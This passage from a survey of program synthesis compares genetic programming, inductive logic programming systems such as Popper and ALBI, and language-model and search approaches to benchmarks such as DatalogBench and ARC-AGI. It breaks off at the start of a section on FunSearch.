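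Genetic programming has also improved. *Origami* (Fernandes, de Franca and Francesquini, 2024) evolves programs around standard patterns of recursion, so the search avoids programs that never finish. A later version, described in *Functional Program Synthesis with Higher-Order Functions and Recursion Schemes* (Fernandes, 2025), was the first to reach a 100% success rate on any PSB2 task. The task was Fuel Cost, according to the results listed in Wizwand's *Program Synthesis on PSB2*. Fernandes also reports the best record against Copilot of any genetic programming method. The system solved Leaders in 40% of runs, but it solved only 11 tasks in all, against PushGP's 17. Its built-in patterns make some programs much easier to find and others harder.

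PSB1 won a ten-year impact award in 2025 from GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation. Helmuth and Spector, who built the benchmark, consider where genetic programming may still do better than language models in their article on the award, *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award* (2026).

Other researchers now use language models inside genetic programming. Some have the model make the mutations, as in *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which evolved Python programs that design walking robots. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (Hernandez, Chang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mutations random and has an agent choose the selection method. The agent can search nine papers on the subject before it writes the code. The tasks were to find formulas that fit data, for example to predict the strength of concrete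 from its ingredients. With GPT-5 mini, the agent consistently wrote a known variant of lexicase selection that keeps every program whose error is close to the best. On six problems, its version did about as well as the researchers' own implementation of that method and generally better than tournament selection. The agent thus saved an expert the work of choosing a selection method, but the search still relied on random variation.

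## Inductive logic programming: Popper and language models on the same problems

Popper is an inductive logic programming system that learns logical rules. When a program fails, Popper works out which other programs must also fail and never tries them, whereas a genetic programming system scores the failed program and may still use it to produce new ones. Stephen Muggleton founded inductive logic programming in 1991, building on Shapiro's work on Prolog in the 1980s, and its researchers consider the field part of machine learning. In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) remark that synthesis researchers from programming languages often accept any program that fits the specification and rarely measure accuracy on unseen cases.

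### Learning what a grandparent is

A task in inductive logic programming has three parts: background facts, positive examples and negative examples. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, state the goal as finding rules that, together with the facts, imply as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. When the data contain no errors, that means all of the first and none of the second. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) gives this small data set for "grandparent":

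| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | a is the father of b and c; b is the father of d and e; i is the mother of a; c is the mother of f and g; f is the mother of h |
| Positive: grandparent and grandchild | (i, b), (i, c), (a, d), (a, e), (a, f), (a, g), (c, h) |
| Negative | (a, b), (b, c), (c, d), (d, e), (e, f), (f, g), (g, h), (h, i) |

One candidate rule in Prolog notation is:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
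```

It reads "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the father of Y". The rule gives (a, d) and (a, e) and no negative example, but it misses the other five pairs. Three more rules, for father–mother, mother–father and mother–mother, cover those, so a program of four rules solves the task. A shorter solution defines a relation that the facts don't contain:

```
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
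parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

Researchers call this predicate invention. The original version of Popper could not do it, although an older system, Metagol, could. If the user had supplied "parent" as a background relation, the last rule alone would have been enough. The chosen relations and the limits on the form of the rules make up the language bias, which restricts the program space as FlashFill's small language does. An expert normally has to supply this bias.

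### What Popper learns from a failed rule

Popper repeats three stages. A constraint solver generates the smallest program that nothing has yet ruled out, Prolog runs it on the examples, and the outcome adds constraints for the solver:

- If the program implies a negative example, it is too general. Any more general program would imply the same negative example, so Popper rules all of those out.
- If the program misses a positive example, it is too specific. Any more specific program would miss it too, so Popper rules out all of those.

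Adding a rule or dropping a condition makes a program more general, and the opposite changes make it more specific. If a rule implies no positive example, Popper can also exclude it from all larger programs without recursion, since it would contribute nothing to them.

Suppose a space for "grandparent" contains six rules: the four correct ones and two wrong ones, "X is the father of Y" and "X is the mother of Y". Any nonempty combination of these rules is a program, so there are 63 programs. The father rule implies the negative example (a, b), so its failure removes all 32 programs that contain it. The mother rule implies none of the listed examples, positive or negative, and its failure removes 16 more. The remaining 15 programs are combinations of the four correct rules. Only the program with all four covers all seven pairs, and Popper reaches it on the 17th test. An enumerator that listed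 the same programs by length would reach it on the 56th. In practice the spaces are much larger, and one of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about 10¹⁶ possible rules.

Cropper and Morel illustrate why negative examples matter with the task of finding the last letter of a word. The positive examples are "laura" → a and "penelope" → e, and the rule "take the second letter" fits both. Only the negative example "emma" → m shows that the rule is wrong, and Popper then also discards every program that contains it. Popper tests three of the eight programs in this search space.

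*Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) traces Popper's method to the counterexample loop of syntax-guided synthesis, although Popper stores constraints on programs, whereas those solvers store failing inputs. Popper will eventually find the shortest solution if its search space contains one.

### ALBI: a language model in place of the solver

*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's loop but replaces the constraint solver with a language model. The model receives the facts, the examples and the relations it may use, and proposes three programs per round. Prolog tests them. If none is right, ALBI tells the model in the next prompt whether the best one was too general or too specific, and lists some of the examples it got wrong. When a rule covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps it and asks the model for rules that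 cover the rest. On "grandparent", it would keep the father–father rule and ask for rules that cover the other five pairs.

ALBI's constraints are sentences in a prompt, so the language model can still propose a program that they exclude, which Popper's solver cannot do. ALBI also cannot establish that no solution exists.

Benterki and colleagues ran both systems on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark suite, which include list programs, the rules of simple games and robot strategies. They ran ALBI again with every name replaced by a code such as p1, to check whether the models relied on meaningful names such as "parent".

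| System | Solved, of 30 | Average rounds | Average seconds | Rounds with coded names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 | 6.8 | 82 | – |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 334 | 2.6 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 398 | 2.5 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1,632 | 1.9 |

Rounds are a poor unit for comparison, because a round of ALBI includes long reasoning by a large model and a round of Popper is one quick test. Popper was four to twenty times faster in elapsed time. Its average time depends heavily on one task, which took 1,186 seconds, nearly half of its total for all 30. The time limit was 1,200 seconds, so on a slightly slower computer Popper would have solved 29 tasks and there would have been no tie. The ALBI variants solved the 1,186-second task in one or two rounds.

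The tie shows that language models can find logical rules without informative names, at least on problems of this size. It cannot rank the systems, since none could have scored higher. Nor does it establish that they are equally reliable on these problems, because a system that fails on one such task in twenty would still have a 21% chance of a perfect score on 30. Benterki and colleagues concede that the perfect scores come partly from using Popper's own suite, which contains the kind of task that Popper can solve. The suite is also public, so contamination may have helped the models even with coded names.

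"Solved" here means that the program fits the given examples, with no test on new ones. One task, a standard analysis of which variables in a program can point to which data, has no negative examples. Gemini produced the textbook solution of four rules, while Popper's program relied on coincidences in the facts and would fail on larger inputs. GPT 5.4 Pro, in a final step meant to shorten programs, turned a correct rule into a wrong one that still fit the examples, and all of these programs count towards the 100%.

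Popper also had help from limits on the number of rules, conditions and variables, which ALBI did without. The language models, however, used Prolog features outside the permitted list, such as a test for inequality. On a task from the logic game Zendo, that test let a model finish in four rounds, while Popper needed 26 without it.

### Harder formulas, where nobody ties

*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses problems hard enough to show differences in the systems' performance. Each task shows several small worlds of objects with unnamed properties and relations, and marks some of the objects. The system must find one logical formula that picks out exactly the marked objects in every world. Unlike Benterki and colleagues, Batzoglou then tested the formulas on new worlds.

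Batzoglou's own system combines a language model with symbolic editing. The model proposes a formula, and a checker lists the objects that the formula misclassifies. If the formula includes too many objects, a search program looks for a condition to add with "and". If it misses some, the program looks for an alternative to add with "or". The model then receives the best formula so far and its remaining errors, and the process repeats for up to six model calls. Batzoglou also ran a control that Khan and colleagues' SymLLM experiment lacked, in which the model gets the original prompt up to six times without help. His system solved more problems than this control in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points.

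For a purely symbolic comparison, he gave two search programs built on Z3 half an hour per task. One searches formulas in general, and the other also uses templates that suit this benchmark. These are the results on the 64 hardest tasks:

| System | Fits all the given worlds | Also right on all the new worlds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated prompts | 78.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with symbolic editing | 89.1% | 32.8% |
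| Z3, general search | 15.6% | 4.7% |
| Z3 with templates | 28.1% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol with symbolic editing fitted 57 tasks, but its formula was right on new worlds in only 21 of them. The Z3 search with templates fitted 18 tasks and was right on new worlds in 16. Its formulas had a median of 16 symbols, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 197 even after simplification. Many of the long formulas list special cases for each world, much like the chains of "if" statements that language models write for programming by example. On a broader set of 300 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro with symbolic editing fitted more tasks than the Z3 search with templates but was right on new worlds less often (35.7% versus 54.3%). Batzoglou created both the benchmark and the templates, so the templates are an unusually good prior for these problems.

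Z3 and the language model each solved tasks that the other missed. Running Z3 first and calling the model only on the remaining tasks raised the share of tasks fitted by 2 to 12 points and cut model calls by 8% to 47%. ReaComp's synthesizers helped a language model in the same way on logic tasks.

Those tasks come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. A generator creates a rule about trains, such as "eastbound trains have a yellow car", and then produces trains that obey it and trains that do not. It can make each negative example identical to a positive one except in what the rule mentions, which removes most accidental patterns. Accuracy falls as the rules get longer. OpenAI's o3 solved 99% of the basic tier and 45% of the hard tier, according to scores that Naik and colleagues list beside their own.

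Other hybrids use a language model in place of the expert and leave the search to a logic system. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2025) had language models read raw text, choose the relations and translate the text into facts, from which a solver learned the rules. *ADVENT* (2026) automates predicate invention, the creation of new relations when the given ones are not enough. A language model proposes relations with Prolog definitions, and Prolog checks that they run and returns their results on positive and negative examples to the model. For example, the model could propose "parent" when the task is to learn "grandparent".

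*Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses the logic system Popper to help check the steps in a language model's reasoning. Popper learns a table of facts about how relations combine, which could include the fact that a mother's mother is a grandmother, and the steps are checked against the table.

### DatalogBench: a question against a table

On *DatalogBench*, language models reached 75.7% and symbolic synthesizers reached 36.0%, but these scores are not directly comparable because the two received different information. The benchmark has 136 tasks from existing Datalog programs. The language models received a question in words, the names and types of the relations, and, in some runs, one worked example. The synthesizers received only the example, a table of input facts with the facts that the program should derive from them. Each synthesizer had five minutes per task.

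| Synthesizer | Method | Returned a program | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGS | Search guided by the examples | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| GenSynth | Genetic search | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| ProSynth | Counterexample loop | 10.3% | 8.1% |

The scoring favoured the synthesizers because the example a tool learned from also counted as a test, and for more than 50 tasks it was the only test. However, the synthesizers were limited in the rules they could write. EGS writes only non-recursive rules, and 78 of the reference programs are recursive. ProSynth's rules could have at most two conditions.

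The benchmark's creators write that these results "compare specifications rather than systems". Suppose the question asks which towns a traveller can reach by train, and the table contains no journey of more than two stages. The table then fits both "one or two stages" and "any number of stages", and no synthesizer can determine from it which one the user meant. The word "reach" in the question implies any number of stages. When only the models solve a task, the reason may therefore be just that the question contains information missing from the table. When only a synthesizer succeeds, the table was sufficient and the models failed to get the program from the words.

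Relation names can also mislead a model. In one task the name suggested people of the same generation, so Claude Opus 5 assumed the relation held in both directions. The data did not support this, and the model's program derived 3,203 correct facts and 3,200 wrong ones.

Coding agents did better than models that answered once. Codex with GPT 5.6 Sol solved 83.1% of the problems, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 solved 86.8%. Their prompts contained no examples, but after each attempt they saw how their program's output differed from the expected output on one example. A program can match a single example and still be wrong. In an average run, 129 of Codex's programs matched the example, and about 17 of those failed on held-out data.

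### When people choose the examples

All of these experiments used examples that researchers or programs had prepared. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, asked 39 people to write examples instead, 25 with a background in computer science and 14 without. Each person read descriptions of six list tasks and gave up to ten examples per task to teach it to a computer. Five systems then learned from each set: Popper, Metagol and Aleph, an older logic system; HL, a Bayesian learner that models human learning; and the 16-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The researchers tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases, where guessing would score 50%, and kept the score of whichever system did best.

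| Task | Examples from people without computer science | With computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Last element | 89% | 93% |
| Length | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Is the list sorted? | 85% | 74% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. A researcher who knew how the systems worked also wrote a set of examples, from which at least one system learned every task perfectly. This set was smaller than the participants' sets. For the task of finding the largest element, it had three examples, while each group averaged almost seven. But two of the researcher's lists for this task had 12 and 14 elements, while most of the participants' lists had fewer than seven.

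Short example lists can fit rules that are simple but wrong. One participant illustrated "last element" with two four-element lists, and a system learned "return the fourth element", which is shorter to write than the recursive rule. The researcher gave a single six-element list. "Return the sixth element" takes more steps to express than "return the last", so a preference for short programs picked the right rule. Another participant gave three sorted lists that all began with 0 or 1 and one unsorted list that began with 3, and a system concluded that a list is sorted if its first element is less than 2.

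Some participants misread a task, for example by giving the first k elements instead of removing them. Excluding such errors raised scores, especially on that task, but most stayed below 100%. When given only two examples, the systems learned better from randomly generated ones than from the participants'.

Hocquette and colleagues report only the best system for each set, so we can't tell whether the language model did better than the logic systems. The language model was also a small one from 2024. A current one would very probably recognise 1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18 as a sorted list, because its prior comes from what people write, not from program length.

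The participants never saw what the systems had learned. Gulwani's FlashFill prototype showed its user the rows on which the programs that still fit the examples disagreed. Here, a list such as [0, 5, 2] would have distinguished "sorted" from "starts with less than 2", since it starts with 0 but is not sorted.

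## ARC-AGI: a benchmark that both traditions entered

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. François Chollet proposed it in 2019, as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Search programs did best at first and neural networks later. Both receive the same examples and no description, whereas Copilot and genetic programming take different inputs.

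The puzzle designers choose examples more carefully than the participants in Hocquette and colleagues' experiment did. Between two and ten people tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, concludes that people can solve all the tasks without training.

### A puzzle as a program

According to the research review *ARC-AGI 2025*, a task usually has two to four pairs of grids and one or two test inputs. Each grid has up to 30 × 30 cells in ten possible colours. The solver must produce the output for each test input with every cell correct, but it may submit two answers.

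Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than the real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for black:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test input
3 0 0     0 0 0      0 5 0     0 0 0      5 0 0
0 0 7  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 4  →  ?
0 0 0     3 0 7      0 0 2     0 5 2      2 0 0
```

Most people would say that the coloured cells fall to the bottom. In Python, the rule is:

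```python
def solve(grid):
    columns = [sorted(c, key=lambda cell: cell != 0) for c in zip(*grid)]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The second line takes the columns one at a time and moves the black cells to the top, leaving the coloured cells in their original order. The last line turns the columns back into rows. Other rules fit both examples too, because no column in them has more than one coloured cell. The left column of the test input has two, and there the rules disagree:

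| Rule | Left column 5, 0, 2 becomes |
|---|---|
| Coloured cells fall and keep their order | 0, 5, 2 |
| Sort each column by colour number | 0, 2, 5 |
| Put the largest number at the bottom and blank the rest | 0, 0, 5 |

The choice depends on a prior, as in all programming by example. People see colours rather than numbers and know that things fall, so they hardly consider the other two rules.

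ARC-AGI differs from FlashFill's problem in two ways. It comes with no domain-specific language, so each entrant has to invent one or use a general language such as Python. It also requires only the output grid, so a system can skip the program and predict the grid directly, as RobustFill did with a network trained to fill in missing cells.

### Which scores can be compared

ARC-AGI-2 has four sets of tasks:

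| Set | Tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | Hidden from entrants |
| Private | 120 | Hidden from entrants |

The contest's public leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private tasks, not the public evaluation tasks. The private tasks decide the prizes. Scores on the public evaluation tasks are the weakest evidence, because developers can study those tasks while building their systems.

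Computing limits matter as much. The contest runs on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. According to Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, entries run without internet access on four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and have twelve hours for all 240 hidden tasks. They calculate that a model with 27 billion parameters can write about 21 million tokens in that time, or 62,000 for each test input, which is enough for one long attempt at each input but not two.

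Commercial models run on their owners' computers, outside these limits. In 2024 a separate track let entrants spend up to $10,000 on them for 500 tasks, or $20 per task. The winner of the 2025 Kaggle contest spent about $0.20 per task.

### Hand-written operations and search

In the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, the successful entrants wrote grid operations by hand and had a computer try combinations of them. The invented puzzle takes three operations: swap rows and columns, move the black cells to the front of each row, and swap rows and columns again. With 150 operations there are about 3.4 million sequences of three, 500 million of four and 11 trillion of six, so this kind of search finds only short programs. The winner solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%.

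Purely symbolic methods led until 2022, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026). Researchers first brought in neural networks to guide the search for programs, by adapting DreamCoder to the puzzles. The best score on the private test set was still only 33% in 2024, when the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the contest, relaunched it.

The limit was the search, not the languages. People have written solvers by hand for 400 of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one small language of grid operations. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) extended this collection using Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 392 further tasks, the model was given five other tasks with their hand-written solvers and wrote five programs, and the researchers kept the shortest correct one. This produced solvers for 361 tasks, or 92%. Two years earlier, most of the text-editing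 programs GPT-4o wrote for HYSYNTH had broken the grammar. However, the ARC tasks have been public since 2019, so Gemini may have been trained on some of them and their solutions.

### Sampling Python programs

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-written operations with Python and the enumeration with GPT-4o. He sampled many programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples. Chen and colleagues had done the same with Codex and unit tests, except that GPT-4o had no description to work from. ARC Prize lists his scores as 43% and 42% on two sets of tasks. GPT-4o with a single attempt at each task scored 5% and 9%, so sampling and testing accounted for most of the tasks his system solved.

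Greenblatt's result prompted Jeremy Berman to add evolutionary search. In Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes Python functions, the computer ranks them by how well they do on the examples, and the model revises the best ones. This scored 53.6% under the $10,000 limit. Greenblatt's filter only accepts or rejects programs, whereas Berman's ranking determines which ones the model revises next. By the test set out in the opening section, Berman's system is better evidence than Greenblatt's that methods from the search tradition were used.

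### Writing a program or predicting the grid

Other 2024 entrants trained a network to write the output grid cell by cell, with no program in between. Researchers call this approach transduction, as opposed to induction, which infers a program. A solver can check a program by running it on the examples, but it can't easily check a predicted grid, because it doesn't have the correct output for the test input. However, a program has to express the whole rule in exact steps, which is hard to do for some rules, such as one that depends on which shape looks most like a face.

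Large grids are also hard to predict without a mistake, a problem that a correct program avoids. If a network gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 900 cells of a 30 × 30 grid right only 41% of the time.

Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), which won ARC Prize's top paper award that year. They made training puzzles with the seed-program method from Li and Ellis's earlier study and trained two copies of the same network on them, one to write the program and the other to write the grid. The two copies solved different puzzles, and together they solved more than either did alone. The program-writing copy did better on exact computation and on rules with several parts, while the grid-predicting copy did better where the rule depended on fuzzy perception.

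On Kaggle, the grid predictors won. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the highest private score of 2024 as 55.5%, by a team called MindsAI, which did not publish its code and so could not win a prize. A team called the ARChitects scored 53.5%. Both used test-time training, which means training the network a little further on each puzzle before it answers. The ARChitects' version works roughly as follows:

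1. Take the puzzle's example pairs, hide the output of one, and treat it as a practice question. Three pairs give three such questions.
2. Multiply the questions by rotating or reflecting all the grids together and by swapping colours. With eight orientations, and with black left alone, three questions become about 8.7 million possible variants.
3. Train the network briefly on a sample of these.
4. Search through the network's possible output grids, abandoning any that becomes too improbable, and choose the grid that stays most probable when the puzzle is rotated or reflected.

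The last step does search, but over answers rather than programs. The system contains no explicit statement of the rule. This fits the opening section's definition of absorption, because neural networks took over a task on which program search had led, and did so without using programs.

### Refining programs in 2025

Systems that write programs continued to improve outside the Kaggle limits. Berman and Eric Pang each built one that combines a language model with evolutionary search, as did Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer with SOAR. Berman's and Pang's scores come from semi-private tasks, while SOAR's comes from public ones.

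| System | What evolves | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | Instructions in English | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang | Programs, with a growing library | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| SOAR | Programs, with further training of the model | 52% | – |

*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that Berman gave up Python because he found the rules of ARC-AGI-2 too complex to express well in code, although he valued functions for being "deterministic and testable". His second system evolves instructions in English instead. It scores a set of instructions by having a language model follow them on the example inputs and comparing the resulting grids with the correct ones. This test is less reliable than running a program, because correct instructions can fail if the model makes a mistake in following them.

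Pang kept the programs and added DreamCoder's idea of a library. His system worked through the public training tasks and saved 538 programs to draw on for new puzzles. The library holds whole programs instead of shared fragments, and the language model can do the adapting for which DreamCoder needed a compression algorithm.

SOAR alternates between having a language model write and revise programs for each puzzle and training the model on those attempts, including the failures. Suppose a puzzle contains the column 5, 0, 2 with the output 0, 5, 2, and the model writes a program that sorts by colour number, which gives 0, 2, 5. The program is wrong for that puzzle but right for an altered puzzle whose output is 0, 2, 5, so SOAR can train the model on the altered puzzle paired with the program. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, turns every program that runs into correct training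 data. Unlike RobustFill's random programs, SOAR's come from attempts at real puzzles. ARC Prize gave SOAR second place among the papers of 2025 and noted that it needs no hand-made language.

Program writing did very badly under the Kaggle limits that year. Barbadillo (2025) spent most of the contest on a system much like SOAR. Search combined with learning beat search alone for the same number of attempts per task, but the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. He took fifth place, at 6.5%, by adapting the previous year's grid prediction. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes how two people spent three months extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. Revising programs never beat sampling more of them.

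The winner, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA called NVARC, scored 24.03% by predicting grids. According to NVIDIA, the team used larger open models to generate many varied puzzles in advance, so that the small model in the contest only had to recognise and adapt patterns. The team also used test-time training. Models small enough to run on the contest's computers could learn to complete a pattern, but they rarely wrote a correct program for a hard rule.

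### Eighty-five percent

The commercial models improved quickly after that. According to Imbue (2026), an AI company that evolves code to solve the puzzles, the best ARC-AGI-2 score at the start of 2026 was 54.2%, by GPT-5.2 Pro. Two and a half months later it was 84.6%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think. In March the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded that the best approaches combine learned models, explicit composition and efficient search. It also said that the scores of leading models still dropped sharply on ARC-AGI-2, which was already out of date.

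ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a goal of 85% on the private tasks for the 2026 Kaggle contest, the last to use ARC-AGI-2. The foundation published the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Tufa Labs, a research company, came second. Both years' scores are on private tasks, and both winners' systems ran offline on Kaggle's machines.

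Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains whether Chen's system wrote programs, predicted grids or did both. His score shows how far the contest progressed in a year, but it can't be used as evidence for either method. The winning code is open source.

Another top-ranked entry did write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. The system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Several agents work on each puzzle independently, in separate workspaces. Each writes a program for the rule, runs it, and revises it based on the result. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate output grids.

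On the falling puzzle, one agent might write a program that sorts by colour number, and another a program that keeps the original order. Both programs pass the examples, but their outputs for the test input differ in the left column. The refiner can compare the two outputs and assess which rule makes more sense. AlphaCode settled such disagreements by counting how many programs produced the same outputs.

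Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's computers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on each token. Nguyen and Trinh put its size at 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active at a time. At the usual 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 250 gigabytes, but the four graphics processors have only 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the remaining parameters at three bits each, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. To save time, a small extra model guesses the next few tokens so that the large one only has to check them. He also recorded the agents' work and used it for reinforcement learning. He selected two versions for ARC-AGI-2 and two for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an interactive test not built on example pairs. In each case, one of the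 two used the weights from this training.

As his title states, Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices and not to any single component. The language model's abilities clearly contributed, since Barbadillo and Trelis had searched for programs under similar limits a year earlier, with weaker models, and solved almost nothing. Berman's judgement that Python was the wrong medium for ARC-AGI-2 also looks weaker now, because a good enough model could write nearly all the rules in Python. Some of Frieder's final answers may have come directly from the refiner and not from a program.

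### What programs added

Nguyen and Trinh entered the same contest and report 189 runs on the semi-private tasks, which gives a better view of the separate contributions. They worked with three open models:

| Model | How it answers | Starting score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters | Predicts the grid, with test-time training | 28.96 | 34.86 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons at length, then writes the grid | 26.81 | 44.03 |
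| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasons, with a tool that checks programs | – | 56.67 |

The starting score for NVARC is an average over several runs, and the best score is from its single best run. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers used the two permitted answers to combine both approaches. The model first produced a grid by reasoning. It then wrote a Python program, whose output could serve as the second answer if the program reproduced the examples. These second answers were seldom wrong. Most of the rise from 26.81 to 44.03 came from this whole procedure, which also made better use of the twelve hours, and less came from further training. The ARC Prize Foundation had measured the unmodified model at 42.4% with no time limit, so part of the gain only recovered performance lost to the time limit.

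Frieder and Nguyen and Trinh used the same large starting model, hardware and scoring tasks, but their results are 30 points apart. Both systems checked programs against the examples. The difference must come from how the agents were organised, how much of the model remained after compression, and the further training, but neither account separates their effects.

Nguyen and Trinh also tried an older idea from the search tradition, training on computer-generated programs. They designed a typed language for grid rules. In the simplest version, a rule picks one object by some measure such as size, transforms its shape, and draws the result, which gives 129,600 possible programs. A larger version has seven families of rules. They searched this language and kept a rule only if its outputs on a fixed set of test grids differed from those of every rule already kept, as enumerative synthesizers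 do with programs. Of 89,600 candidate rules in the larger version, 37,102 passed.

They then generated puzzles for each rule and checked that the examples were good enough to identify the rule. Each of the nearest competing rules had to fail on at least two of the puzzle's six pairs. The falling puzzle above would not pass this check, because sorting by colour number fits both of its examples. This process produced 95,993 puzzles with known solutions.

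The synthetic puzzles did not help. Training the NVARC model further on 1,920 real tasks raised its average from 28.96 to 31.72, and no version trained with the synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. The synthetic puzzles differed from the real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, against 70% in the public evaluation set, and every synthetic puzzle used six colours. NVARC's own invented puzzles, which language models generated, had been central to its success in 2025, although a model already trained on those may have had little left to gain from more. RobustFill had learned well from random programs, but the hidden rules in ARC-AGI are ones that a person thought worth posing, and a grammar has no information about which rules those are.

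### Search with little or no neural network

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reverses the division of labour in Berman's system. A language model writes programs for a puzzle in a small domain-specific language, and these form the starting population for a genetic algorithm. The algorithm then mutates and combines programs with no further calls to the model, so the length of the search depends only on ordinary processors. HYSYNTH keeps only rule weights from its model's programs, whereas this method keeps the programs themselves and can repair them.

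AlexNot has no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it to see how far symbolic methods could get alone. It scores a program by its errors on the examples and by its length, so the best program is the one that describes the puzzle most briefly. This score is a practical version of Solomonoff's prior. AlexNot finds programs by evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers based on notions that people have from early childhood, such as objects and symmetry. It keeps many programs, so it produces a set of possible answers with different weights. For the falling puzzle, it could return the grids from two of the competing rules as its two permitted attempts.

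AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time each. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of the 2025 winners' cost. They describe the score as level with the top three private scores of 2025, which were 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. That comparison is too generous, because they could see the public tasks while writing their pattern-matchers, and nobody could see the private ones.

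AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the twelve hours for another method. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods together do better than either alone. The result is suggestive, but NVARC's score varies between identical runs. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96 for the released model, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so NVARC by itself would score at least 31.53 about once in eleven runs. They also raised the same model's average to 33.06 without program search, by training it on more real puzzles and making better use of the graphics processors.

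## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolutionary search with a language model

In several ARC-AGI systems, a language model revises the best programs from earlier rounds. Google DeepMind applied the same kind of loop to unsolved problems with FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both systems keep the structure of genetic programming but replace its random changes with changes written by a language model.

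### The language model as mutation operator

PushGP changes programs at random, whereas a language model trained on code can work more like a programmer, who reads the program and rewrites the part that looks wrong. The system puts high-scoring programs in the prompt, and the model writes a new version. With one program in the prompt, this corresponds to mutation. With several, it is closer to crossover, because the model can combine their ideas. A scorer then runs the new program, and programs with better scores are more likely to appear in later prompts.

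In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and colleagues used a language model to mutate programs that generate walking robots. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues credit that work as the first to show that a language model and an automatic score can form a loop that keeps improving programs. They describe their own system, FunSearch, as genetic programming in a broad sense. They argue that designing good mutations by hand requires knowledge of the particular problem, whereas a language model has already learned common patterns from human code.

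### How FunSearch looks for cap sets

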